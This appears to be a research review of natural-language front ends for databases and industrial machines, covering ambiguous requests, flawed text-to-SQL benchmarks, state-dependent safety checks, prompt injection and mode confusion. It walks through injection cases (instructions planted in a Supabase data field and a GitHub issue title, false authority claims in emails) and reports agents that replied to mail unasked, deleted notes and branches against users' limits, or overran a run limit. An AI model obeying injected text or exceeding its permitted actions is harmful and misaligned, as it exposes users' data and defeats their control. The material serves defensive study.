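Other requests have two correct translations. *Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas." The price might apply to both kinds of business or only to the wellness programs. Either way, the query first fetches the programs with `SELECT Name FROM Wellness_Retreat WHERE Price = 150`. It then adds only the $150 spas under the first reading, or all the spas under the second.

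| Reading | Query for the spas | Combined result |
|---|---|---|
| Both cost $150 | `SELECT Name FROM Day_Spa WHERE Price = 150` | 2 names: Mountain Retreat and Oasis Day Spa |
| Only the programs cost $150 | `SELECT Name FROM Day_Spa` | 6 names: the same two, plus the Escape, Paradise, Serenity and Zen day spas |

Both queries run, and English grammar allows both readings. In a search, the wrong reading returns four unwanted names or leaves out four that the user wanted. In a request to "delete the 2019 invoices and receipts", the wrong reading could delete the receipts from every other year too.

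Two readings can also produce the same result by accident. If every spa in the database charged $150, both queries would return the same list, and nobody would discover the ambiguity until a spa changed its price. Yin and colleagues' software compares the results of competing readings and deliberately ignores readings whose results match on the current data. That is reasonable for a question asked once, but riskier for a query that someone saves and runs every month.

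### Scope, reference and unit

The spa request is ambiguous in scope, which is how much of the sentence a word applies to. Words such as "every" can create a similar ambiguity. "Show the alarms for every pump" could mean each pump's own list of alarms, or only the alarms that all the pumps have in common.

A request is ambiguous in reference when a word could point to more than one thing. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) describes a question about the "Doctor's diagnosis" for a medical database in which two tables have a diagnosis column. Another question asked which driver was slowest on the third lap of the French Grand Prix, but the database holds several races of that name, and the question could mean any one of them or all of them together.

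Ambiguous units are especially awkward for machine settings. If a dryer's humidity is at 50 percent, "reduce it by 10 percent" could mean a tenth less (45 percent) or ten percentage points less (40 percent). An adjust function like Hofmann and colleagues' accepts either a percentage or a fixed amount, so both tool calls would be valid. Units of time cause the same problem. Venkat and Anjali describe a safety officer who has to report how much of a chemical an organisation used last year, from systems that use different units and define a year differently.

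One request can leave several of these choices open. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines an ambiguous request as one with more than one valid solution, and lists the choices a user would have to make to leave only one. For example, a user asking about the performance of senior staff would have to choose a measure of performance, a definition of seniority (age, rank or joining date) and a threshold. Three independent choices with only two options each would give a request eight readings.

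### Current scores and faulty answer keys

BIRD is the best-known test of translating questions into SQL. Each question comes with a database and a reference query written by a person, and a model's query counts as correct if it returns the same result as the reference. According to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*, Google's system scored 80.04 percent, against about 72.8 percent for GPT-5.5 and 70.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The human score usually used for comparison is 92.96 percent.

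Many of the reference answers behind these scores are wrong, so the leading system's true error rate may differ from the one in five that its score suggests. Jin and Zhu had SQL experts review 498 BIRD questions with help from an AI agent and found errors in 263 of them (52.8 percent). In Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder test, they found errors in 76 of the 121 questions with published answers. The most common cause was that the person who wrote the answer had misunderstood the data. Ambiguity affected 78 of the 263 faulty BIRD questions.

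Some of the human mistakes look like the ones people worry about in models. One Spider question asked about the weather near latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, which is in the Persian Gulf north of Qatar. The reference query swapped the two numbers and searched in north-western Ukraine.

Jin and Zhu then corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 systems. One, CHESS, rose from 62 to 81 percent and from seventh place to a tie for first. Another fell from second to eleventh.

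*SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit, found a lower but still large error rate. It combined the judgements of several models and estimated that about 37 percent of the answers in BIRD's development set and 27 percent of those in the original Spider test are wrong. A manual check of 200 BIRD questions found 68 errors, 47 of which remained after the BIRD team's revision in November 2025. With so many errors, the rankings cannot reliably separate the top system from the next 20. Estimates differ because auditors define errors differently, but all the recent ones are too large to ignore.

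Models do much better on corrected questions. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) trained an open-weight model on 2,500 questions that experts had checked and corrected. It scored 93.8 percent on a fully corrected part of BIRD, which matches the human figure, although the people were tested on different questions. It scored 91.4 percent on a version with corrected answers but the original flawed questions.

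Comparing results can also overstate a model's accuracy. Zhu and Choi found a false positive rate of 32.8 percent when they judged queries only by their output, because a wrong query can return the right rows on a particular database. Most of this evidence concerns reading data. The BIRD questions that Jin and Zhu audited only fetch rows, and *BIRD-INTERACT* criticises earlier conversational tests for often leaving out operations that change the database. A high score on BIRD is therefore little evidence of how safely a model would update or delete records.

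### What better models can fix

Dropped minus signs and repeated calls will probably become rarer as models improve on those Hofmann and colleagues used, which date from 2025. The request had one clear meaning in each case, and at least one of the five models usually got it right. Better models should also write better SQL and inspect unfamiliar data more carefully.

Ambiguous requests are different because a model may not be able to tell which reading the user wants without asking. Dutta and colleagues took 1,141 ambiguous database questions and turned each valid reading into a separate conversation, 2,689 in all. In each conversation, a simulated user wanted one reading and would reveal it only if the model asked or got it wrong. A model that gives a single answer without asking can match only one reading of each question, so its first answer can be right in at most 1,141 of the 2,689 conversations,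 or 42 percent, however capable it is.

The models rarely asked clarifying questions. GPT-5.4 got through 36.0 percent of the conversations without a wrong assumption or a needless question, compared with 37.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 34.8 percent for Phi-4, a much smaller model. The gap widened once the user had corrected the wrong assumptions. GPT-5.4 reached 66.2 percent accuracy, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 53.5 percent and Phi-4 reached 44.6 percent. The stronger models were better at writing the query once they knew what the user wanted, but hardly better at guessing it. Clarifying questions can get past the 42 percent limit, but they take some of the user's time and patience.

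In-car assistants also tend to act too soon. Kirmayr and colleagues found that even leading reasoning models handled fewer than half of the ambiguous requests correctly on every attempt, and attributed the failures to premature actions.

*Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* offers a way to measure the two problems separately.

 This 2026 paper uses questions that epidemiologists put to a database of patient records. For each question, a model writes out several possible interpretations and then generates three queries for each one. If *R* is the result and *I* is the interpretation, the entropy *H*(*R*) measures how much the results vary overall, and *H*(*R*|*I*) measures how much they still vary once the interpretation is fixed. The difference,

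*H*(*R*) − *H*(*R*|*I*),

is the variation that comes from the ambiguity of the question. Suppose the spa request has two equally likely readings, and each always produces its own list of names. Then *H*(*R*) is 1 bit and *H*(*R*|*I*) is 0, so all the variation comes from the request. If the lists still vary when the reading is fixed, the model is unstable, and a better one could help.

Running the same request several times is a weaker way to separate right answers from wrong ones. Venkat and Anjali had GPT-5.1 answer each question in the original Spider test five times. Answers that passed the study's checks and appeared in at least four of the five runs were right 95.7 percent of the time, compared with 92.6 percent for all answers. Agreement helps to catch an unstable model, but a model can also misread a question the same way every time. For example, all five runs could return six spas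 to a user who wanted two.

Written rules can settle some ambiguities in advance. Wu and colleagues had a model compare successful and failed conversations and write guidance for the in-car assistant based on what it learned. With this guidance, GPT-5.5 passed all three attempts on 94.5 percent of tasks, up from 59.9 percent, but these were the same tasks the guidance came from. On a hidden set of tasks, a newer model with the guidance passed all three attempts on 70 percent.

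A plant could likewise decide that "reduce by 10 percent" always means a tenth of the current value, and build that rule into the front end. Operators would then have to learn the rule, which brings back some of the training that plain language was supposed to avoid.

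## Can a system tell from the words alone whether a command is safe and genuine?

A language front end can translate a request correctly and still propose a command that nobody should run at that moment. "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" names the variable, the value and the unit, so it leaves little room for the mistakes that models make with signs and verbs. But the command is unsafe if somebody is reaching into the machine, and its wording doesn't show whether anyone is.

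Taukoor and colleagues write the two steps as two functions. Translation, *T*(*c*) → *a*, takes the command *c* and returns the proposed action *a*. The admission check, *A*(*c*, *s*, *a*), takes the command, the system state *s* and the action, and returns "allow" or "deny". Translation sometimes depends on the state too, since "close whichever valve is open" can't be translated until somebody checks the valves. When a request names one specific action, translating it doesn't require knowing the state, but deciding whether to allow it often does.

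### One command with two right answers

In their example, if the other safety conditions hold, the right answer is "allow" while the machine's light curtain (a protective light beam) is clear and "deny" while something interrupts it.

The same command can be safe and genuine in one state but not in another. A judge, human or machine, that sees only the words and follows a fixed rule will give the same answer in both states, so it will be wrong in one of them.

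Answering at random doesn't help. If the judge says "allow" with probability *q*, it is right with probability *q* when the curtain is clear and 1 − *q* when it isn't. The expected number of right answers across the two states is

*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1.

A more cautious judge has a lower *q*, but it blocks legitimate commands exactly as often as it blocks dangerous ones.

Taukoor and colleagues present this as an application of an established limit on decisions with hidden information. The proof makes no assumption about the judge's size or training, so a better model or a longer safety prompt can't overcome the limit. It does assume that the right answer depends on the state. If a machine's limit is 500 RPM, a request for 5,000 is wrong in every state, and a judge can reject it using only the words and a list of permitted ranges. The proof also assumes that the judge has to answer. A front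 end with a function for reading variables, like Hofmann and colleagues', could check the light curtain first, but then it would no longer be judging from the words alone.

### Fifteen pairs and four models

To see how models behave on either side of this limit, Taukoor and colleagues wrote 15 pairs, each with one command and two states that require opposite answers. The pairs cover a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door, and in 12 of them the two states differ in only one value. For example, "Switch the heater on" is acceptable at 40 °C and forbidden at 92 °C.

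They gave the pairs, along with 20 unpaired cases, to four open-weight models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. Each model first received only the command, then the command with the equipment's rules, and then the command with the rules and the current state. It answered "allow" or "deny" five times per case, and the researchers took the most frequent answer. A pair counted as correct only if both answers were right.

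| Judge | Pairs correct, text only | Pairs correct, text and rules | Pairs correct, text, rules and state | Single cases correct, text only | Single cases correct, text, rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 33 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 18 of 50 | 43 of 50 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 17 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
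| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 29 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Always "deny" | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 33 of 50 | 33 of 50 |

No model reliably told the paired cases apart without the state. The three successes in the first two columns were luck, because the prompts were identical and the model's answers varied from call to call.

The single-case scores are a misleading measure of ability. From the text alone, Mistral Small 24B denied every command and scored 66 percent, while Mistral 7B allowed every command and scored 34 percent. Denying everything scored higher because the test had 33 unsafe cases and 17 safe ones. The ranking would have reversed if those counts had been swapped.

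The same thing happened after the models received the state. Llama 3.1 8B got 34 single cases right, six more than Mistral 7B and one more than always answering "deny" would get. But it denied 94 percent of the cases and got no pairs right, while Mistral 7B got four. Paired scoring gives no credit for always giving the same answer, whatever the mix of cases.

Mistral 7B gave different answers within only four of the 15 pairs, and it got both answers right in all four. Random guessing would also get both right in about a quarter of pairs, but it would get both wrong just as often. The researchers then swapped the two states within each pair, so that the right answers reversed. Mistral Small 24B now got 14 pairs right, Qwen 11, Mistral 7B four and Llama one. The first three models were evidently responding to the values, though the test can't show whether they reasoned about them or matched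 patterns.

When Qwen had the rules but no state, it gave no clear "allow" or "deny" in 37 of the 50 cases. Some of the models' replies mentioned the missing values, and pointing out the gap would have been sensible. But the instructions didn't offer that option, and every case got a verdict when the researchers allowed longer replies. A deployed front end should let the model defer.

The scores come from a small test that Taukoor and colleagues wrote themselves. Only the filling station's rules came from a real controller program. No command ran on real or simulated equipment, and the state data were complete, current and clearly named, which plant data often aren't. The four models are small and date from 2025 or earlier. A current leading model would probably solve more pairs when given the state, but the proof rules out any reliable improvement without it.

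### Filters that receive only the text

Many builders put a content filter, a model that flags harmful text, in front of another model. Taukoor and colleagues ran two of these filters, Llama-Guard 3 and Granite Guardian 3, on 209 commands without giving either one any rules or state.

| Type of command | Number | Flagged by Llama-Guard 3 | Flagged by Granite Guardian 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks to bypass a protection | 87 | 53 | 85 |
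| Asks for a value outside the permitted range | 35 | 4 | 27 |
| Claims approval without evidence | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Safe or unsafe depending on an interlock | 28 | 0 | 12 |
| Harmless under normal conditions | 49 | 2 | 26 |

Granite Guardian 3 caught nearly all the requests to bypass a protection, whose wording reveals the hazard. It flagged 43 percent of the interlock commands but also 53 percent of the harmless commands, so its flags carried no useful information about the interlocks. An operator who saw half of ordinary requests flagged would also soon stop taking the flags seriously.

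Translation didn't screen out the hazards either. Mistral 7B, acting as a translator with a list of variables and ranges, proposed actions for 123 of the 132 requests in the table's first three rows. Only one of the other nine replies was an explicit refusal. A translator is meant to work out what the operator asked for, so this is not necessarily a fault. It becomes one when the next piece of software runs whatever the translator proposes, and Hofmann and colleagues' design had no safety check at that point.

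When the translator was also told to refuse unsafe requests, the number of hazardous requests that led to a proposed action fell from 123 to 83. Most out-of-range requests no longer led to one, but 66 of the 87 bypass requests and all ten claims of approval still did. No harmless command stopped working, so the instruction was worth having, but nothing enforced it.

### Translate, read the state, check the rules, decide

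These results imply an order of steps for a safe design. The software first has to translate the request into a proposed action, because the rules apply to actions and variables, not to sentences. It then reads the current state from a validated source. The operator's sentence doesn't count as one, so the software should treat "the guard is shut, set the speed to 100" the same as "set the speed to 100". Finally, it checks the proposed action against every applicable rule before allowing or denying it.

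A language model could do the checking, but Mistral Small 24B still got two of the 15 pairs wrong with perfect data. Taukoor and colleagues also wrote a short program that applied the rules directly, and it got all 15 right. That was certain to happen, because the same rules had defined the right answers, so the result confirms only that the information was sufficient. A program does at least apply a rule the same way every time, and an engineer can read it. If the rule itself is wrong or missing, the program will be wrong just as consistently. (Some engineering products already work this way.)

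*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the company Refiant and Imperial College London, extends the check beyond interlocks. It scores the action a model recommends separately from the model's diagnosis of the fault. A model may correctly recognise that a reactor has lost its cooling but then recommend a step that relies on a suspect flow reading or that the plant's procedures forbid.

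Their software turns each recommendation into a structured record and puts it through five gates. The record must be complete, its evidence must be valid and consistent with the plant's state, and it must address the relevant hazard. The action must be within the model's authority and the plant's procedures, and its predicted physical consequences must be acceptable. A record that fails any gate gets no overall score rather than a low one, so a good explanation can't make up for an unsafe action. When the evidence is poor, "hold", "verify" and "escalate" count as proper actions.

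This describes admission more realistically than a single yes-or-no rule does, but the work is at an early stage. The same team wrote both released plant profiles, one for a reactor and one for a distillation column. Misra and colleagues list reference evaluations of actual models as a next step.

### When the state changes after the check

A check on the current state is valid only while that state lasts. Suppose the software reads the light curtain as clear and approves 100 RPM, and a technician reaches into the machine a second later. If the command arrives after that, the machine starts while the technician is reaching into it, even though every step was correct given the information available at the time. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

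*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of language model agents acting on information that may have changed since they read it. It examined 66 office tasks, such as managing a calendar or making bank transfers, that needed at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call assumed that something read by an earlier call was still true. The tasks came from an existing test and involved no industrial equipment, so the result doesn't estimate how often this happens in plants. But it suggests that the pattern is normal wherever an agent reads information before acting on it.

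Language models lengthen the gap because the model has to process the result of one call before it makes the next. In the Slack tasks, the gap averaged 1.7 seconds. Lilienthal and Hong cut it to 0.07 seconds by joining the two calls into one function, which removed the model's turn between them. Their other defences helped much less. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced vulnerable plans from 55 to 53, and an automatic monitor caught only 14 percent of the vulnerable sequences that the agent planned.

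The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only two papers on this problem. The other paper found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents, where a page can change after the agent plans a click but before it clicks.

A database command can include the condition it depends on, which removes the gap between checking and acting. `UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE id = 7 AND status = 'open'` cancels the order only if it is still open when the database makes the change. If one query checked that the order was open and a separate, unconditional update then cancelled it, somebody could ship the order in between.

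Software can't keep a technician's arm still, so a plant can shorten the gap between the check and the command but not remove it. Human approval can lengthen that gap. If the system checks the state, asks the operator for a "y" and waits two minutes for the answer, the check is two minutes old when the command runs. The check therefore belongs after the approval, immediately before the write. Even then, someone may break the beam ten seconds after the machine starts, too late for any check on the original command to catch. So Taukoor and colleagues want plants to keep the controller's own interlocks, which work regardless of what the front end has approved.

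### Safe commands that nobody authorised

An admission check with perfect state data can still allow a command from someone who had no right to give it. If the light curtain is clear, the interlock allows 100 RPM whether a visitor or the shift supervisor typed the request.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and adds, "this request has been approved by the department head". The sentence reads the same whether or not the approval exists. Their proof works like the one about the light curtain, with the approval as the hidden state. In one world the department head approved the refund, and in the other an attacker wrote the same email. If everything the agent can verify is also the same in both worlds, the agent must pay with the same probability in each, so it can pay fewer fraudulent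 claims only by refusing more genuine ones.

Resolving this again requires information from outside the text. A cryptographic signature from the department head, an entry in an approvals register or a question to the user would distinguish the two situations. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that indistinguishable cases may not exist in every deployment, depending on what the agent can verify. They expect such cases to become more common as agents gain autonomy, since each verification method covers only some of the claims an attacker could make.

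Checking that a command is genuine may be easier in a plant than in an email assistant, because a plant has a limited number of operators and actions and can require a login for each. The Saint-Luc hospital assistant already works this way, using an access token. But a login proves only which account is in use, and someone else may be using an unlocked terminal.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested whether filters can recognise a false claim of authority. They generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that company policy had already authorised the user's email assistant to reply, and the other merely said that an automated reply would be fine. Two of Meta's filters, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at picking out the emails with the claim, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. These filters look for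 typical attack phrases such as "ignore all instructions", and the emails contained none, so the scores reflect the limits of what the filters cover more than a malfunction.

The researchers then gave the emails to an assistant based on Llama 3.3 70B, whose user had asked only for a summary. The assistant should not have replied to any of them, but it replied to 54 percent of the emails with the claim and 50 percent of those without. The false claim of authority made little difference because the model was already going beyond what the user had asked for. A version trained to resist prompt injection did worse, replying to 88 and 85 percent. Neither version could have replied without the send function, which wasn't needed for a summary.

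Misra and colleagues apply a similar principle to claims in the model's own output. Their framework fixes the model's authority in advance at one of three levels, from advice to limited autonomy. Poor evidence or abnormal conditions can narrow that authority during an incident, but model output claiming that a broader action is necessary can't widen it. They want software to judge evidence by its source, not by how the text describes it. A temperature from the plant's sensor channel is therefore a different kind of evidence from the same temperature typed into the chat.

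### Text that the model treats as an instruction

Even when the right person has logged in, the operator's request is only part of what the model receives. The prompt may also contain a manual, a maintenance ticket, database rows or an engineer's label for a sensor. Prompt injection happens when the model treats part of this added text as an instruction. For example, the operator asks for a summary of open tickets, and a sentence in one ticket leads the model to call a function the operator didn't request.

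In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why prompt injection is so hard to stop. SQL injection, an older attack, slips database commands into an ordinary form field such as a surname. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which mark the surname as data so that the database never runs it as a command. A language model has no equivalent protection. It receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, and although builders can label some of the text as data, nothing forces the model to treat it as data.

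David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its privileges for them.

*Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), by the database company Supabase, describes a demonstration involving its own product. Researchers at General Analysis placed instructions in a data field that an outsider could fill in. When a developer later used an AI agent to read that field, the agent fetched private data and wrote it where the outsider could see it. Supabase's rules on which rows each account may see were still in force, but they didn't stop the agent because it had higher privileges. Supabase knew of no customer who had lost data this way.

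Supabase had already tried two text-based defences. It wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow instructions inside them, and it experimented with models that classify dangerous content. Both reduced the risk without removing it. The company now advises customers never to connect an agent directly to production data, the live data a business runs on. It also offers a read-only mode, which stops an injected instruction from changing records but not from exposing them.

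When the coding assistant Cline was attacked in February 2026, the project was using a Claude-based agent to sort problem reports that the public submitted on GitHub. According to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), from the blog grith.ai, the agent treated text in the title of one report as an instruction. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown person reportedly combined this with a weakness in the project's build system to obtain publishing credentials. On 17 February someone used them to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines.

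People downloaded that version about 4,000 times in eight hours. Cline said the release delivered no malicious code. The company revoked the credentials the same day and found no evidence that user data had leaked. The damage was small mainly because of what the intruder chose to install. Even a clerical task like sorting problem reports was risky here, because the agent doing it read text from strangers and ran close enough to the release system for that text to affect it.

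CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight American and foreign partners, lists prompt injection among the risks of AI in industrial control, though it cites no case in a plant. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. It also recommends sending data out of the control network for the AI to use, instead of giving the AI a standing connection into it.

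David C argues that blocking known attack phrases offers little protection because an attacker can reword them endlessly. Limits on what the model can do are more dependable, since they hold even when the model has been fooled. One such limit, which David C takes from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. A front end reading an outside contractor's ticket would then have only the contractor's rights, so it could summarise the ticket but not change a set point that the contractor couldn't change.

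## What does research on mode confusion say about these interfaces?

If a front end drops some of its privileges while the model reads a contractor's ticket, the plant is safer, but the operator must also keep track of which privileges remain. The same request to change a set point would work before the model opened the ticket and fail afterwards. Airline pilots have for decades used automation that responds differently to the same input depending on its mode, and human factors researchers have studied how pilots lose track of the mode.

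### From mode error to mode awareness

The psychologist Donald Norman explained mode error by describing how a designer could deliberately cause mistakes, which is to make the same action do different things in different modes. The text editor vi works this way. Typing `dw` deletes a word in command mode but adds the letters "dw" to the text in insert mode. A user who makes this mistake knows the goal and the right keys, and is wrong only about the mode.

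Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that this account was too narrow for modern cockpits. The early research dealt with devices such as word processors, which change mode only when the user does something. On those devices, a mistaken belief about the mode does no harm until the user acts on it, and the result usually appears at once. An airliner's automation can also change mode when the aircraft reaches an altitude the crew entered earlier, or to keep the aircraft within safe limits. On the Boeing 737-300, for example, if a pilot selects too fast a climb, the automation switches to a mode that protects the airspeed.

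Pilots therefore need mode awareness, the ability to know what the automation is doing and to anticipate what it will do next. They can lose it without touching anything, and their error is then a failure to step in. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, quotes a 737 captain whose autopilot was turning onto an assigned heading when the aircraft hit turbulence from another plane. The autopilot dropped into a different mode and kept turning. Neither pilot noticed until air traffic control called, when they were about 70 degrees off course.

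A pilot's own input can also change the mode indirectly. Sarter and Woods describe the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore, where the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Within that range, the selection also switched the autopilot into open descent, a mode that idled the engines. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot didn't realise how close the aircraft was to the old target, and so had no reason to look for a mode change. The crew discovered the change ten seconds before impact.

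Woods and Sarter (1998) found in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* that automation surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user doesn't fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback. Crews generally notice the problem from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays, which may leave too little time to recover.

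A language front end can meet all three conditions. One request may set off a series of tool calls, no operator can calculate how the model will respond, and the feedback may be a single sentence at the end. But this argument rests on a resemblance to cockpit automation, and the cockpit studies can't show how often a language front end would lead to trouble in a plant.

### Twenty pilots and an aborted takeoff

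Sarter and Woods tested mode awareness by having 20 airline pilots fly a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 simulator. Fourteen had already flown the aircraft in service, and six were finishing their training on it.

Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abort the takeoff at about 40 knots with the autothrottles on. The autothrottles set engine thrust automatically, and below 64 knots they keep moving the thrust levers towards takeoff power. If a pilot pulls the levers back, they move forward again unless the pilot disconnects the autothrottles. From 64 knots, the pilot can position the levers by hand.

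Sixteen of the 20 pilots described pulling the throttles back, reversing the engines and braking, but left out disconnecting the autothrottles. When the researchers asked directly about that step, three realised they had missed it. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back "just in case". Four pilots included the step straight away, although one knew it only as standard procedure and couldn't say what it was for.

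The study shows that pilots can have thousands of hours in the air and still not know which system is in charge. Thirteen pilots didn't understand how the autothrottles behave during takeoff. Three more could explain it but hadn't applied it to the question, a problem Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge. The 80 percent failure rate might not hold in a real emergency, because the pilots only described the abort. If they had been flying it, some might have felt the levers pushing forward and worked out why.

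Later in the flight, the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The related symbols vanished from the display the pilots were looking at, and some pilots took several minutes to notice. Designers of language front ends could easily repeat this design mistake, since a user who sees no warning in a chat can't tell whether one failed to appear or there was nothing to warn about.

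Pilots also entered new targets and forgot to engage a mode that would act on them. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Sarter and Woods thought the pilots were treating the system like a human colleague, who would know to fly to a new altitude. A language model will often supply the missing step, which prevents this error, but the operator then depends on the model to infer which step was missing.

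### The crash near Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flown by the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) gives the investigating commission's findings. The plane crashed because it was descending at 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the normal rate, and the crew did not correct it.

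The A320's autopilot could control a descent in either of two modes. In both modes, pilots set the value with the same knob and read it in the same window, where the numerals were three times the size of the letters identifying the mode.

| Mode | Window | Meaning | Rate of descent on this approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight path angle | −3.3 | 3.3 degrees below the horizontal | About 800 feet per minute |
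| Vertical speed | −33 | 3,300 feet per minute | 3,300 feet per minute |

The captain had worked out during his briefing that the approach called for an angle of 3.3 degrees. The commission considered it quite probable that he then made one of two mistakes. He may have entered 3.3 without switching out of vertical speed mode, either because he forgot or because he pressed an identical button nearby. Or he may have meant to use vertical speed mode but entered the angle he had in mind from the briefing. The commission did not rule out a fault in the control panel, but thought it very improbable.

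Nobody knows which of these happened. Fire destroyed the main flight data recorder's tape, and a second recorder with the same data survived only in part. Neither was built to record what the crew selected on the panel or what the screens showed. By comparing the surviving data with simulations, the investigators concluded that the autopilot was "almost certainly" in vertical speed mode. They could establish what the aircraft did but had to infer what the captain meant it to do. They recommended research into filming instrument panels to give later investigators better evidence.

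The descent lasted just under a minute. The commission estimated that the vertical speed reading turned amber about 40 seconds before impact and stayed amber. With 28 seconds left, the captain saw that the aircraft was going too fast and extended the airbrakes, apparently without asking why it had sped up. Both pilots were busy lining up with the runway because radar guidance had left them to one side of the approach path. A white box marks each mode change on the A320's main display for ten seconds, but a pilot has to look almost directly at the text to read it.

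Mode confusion, if it occurred, was only one of several causes. Both pilots were new to the A320, with 162 and 61 hours on it. They spoke little and skipped required checks, and the aircraft had no ground proximity warning system. The commission could not show that the panel's design had caused the accident.

Strasbourg also differs from Bangalore. If the captain did enter the wrong value, the autopilot didn't change mode by itself and followed the panel settings exactly. The original error was the kind Norman had described in word processors, and it became fatal because nobody noticed it in time.

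The commission learned of at least two earlier incidents, in different countries, in which crews had confused the same two modes. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulators had heard of them. At least one airline had already forbidden its crews to use the flight path angle mode because it didn't want to pay for the extra training. According to *Airbus A320-111*, a case summary by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, the window on later A320s shows the full figure, −3300, in vertical speed mode.

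### What counts as a mode in a language front end?

The same request in a chat window can do different things, even though the window has no mode switch marked "vertical speed". For a language front end, a mode can be any condition that changes what a request does but that the operator doesn't restate in the request. Possible modes include the permission setting, the connected environment, the conversation history, the instructions hidden in the prompt, and the model version.

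Calling these conditions modes implies that they change the outcome and that people lose track of them. Several studies have tested the first claim directly. Most of the evidence on the second comes from *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026), which reconstructs 30 public incidents involving coding agents, language models that edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer.

| Condition | Does it change the outcome? | Do people lose track of it? |
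|---|---|---|
| Permission setting | Yes, in incidents that others reproduced | Yes, in Yan's incidents |
| Connected environment | Yes, by the way databases work | Argument only |
| Conversation history | Yes, in Sinha and colleagues' tests with planted errors | Yes, in Yan's incidents |
| Hidden instructions | Yes, in Taukoor and colleagues' test of a translator told to refuse unsafe requests | Yes, in Yan's incidents |
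| Model version | Probably, since Hofmann and colleagues' five models handled the same commands differently | Argument only |

The effect of a command depends on the connected environment. `DELETE FROM orders` empties a practice table on a test database but destroys a company's records on the live one, a distinction made familiar by widely reported data losses. An administrator typing the command at a console can also lose track of the connection. A language model front end adds the risk that the model will choose or change the connection as part of a longer task.

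A supplier can replace a model without changing anything on the operator's screen. An operator who has learned that "drop motorspeed 5" lowers the speed by five would then be relying on experience with a different system. Hofmann and colleagues compared different models, not successive versions of one, so their results only suggest how much an update might change.

A typical airliner has about 25 cockpit modes, according to Boeing research that Rosenkrans cites, and each has a name that fits on a display. A language-model front end with three permission settings, two databases, two sets of instructions and two models already has 24 combinations, and conversation history adds an unlimited number of further states. A designer can show which database is connected, but most of the states that come from conversation history have no short label. For example, after three requests about line 3, the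 model may treat a new request as referring to line 3 too.

### Thirty episodes with coding agents

Yan searched the public issue trackers of three coding agents and found 1,161 candidate reports. A script ranked them by how clearly they described a serious action, an expected limit and an attempt to recover. Yan assessed 106 of them and reconstructed 30 episodes: 14 from Claude Code, 12 from OpenAI Codex and four from Gemini CLI. For each episode, Yan compared the limit the user had relied on with what the software enforced.

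| What went wrong | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The control worked as built, but the user couldn't see what it covered | 17 | A "demo mode" for screen sharing switched off a user's project permissions for three days |
| The user relied on a written instruction as if software enforced it | 5 | An agent deleted thousands of current notes after the user asked to see the old ones first |
| The user didn't know the agent or tool could do something | 5 | A user's sign-in email address ended up in ten saved versions of a project |
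| A control that the user understood correctly failed | 3 | A task limited to 17 runs ran 116 times, by the user's own count |

The clearest failure of a control involved Gemini CLI. A user wrote rules to stop the agent from deleting branches, which are separate lines of work within a project, and from running other dangerous commands. The tool listed 14 deny rules as active, but the agent then deleted a branch twice. Another contributor reproduced the fault and found that the software had loaded the rules but didn't apply them to shell commands, the typed instructions an agent sends to the computer. The user recovered the branch from a remote copy.

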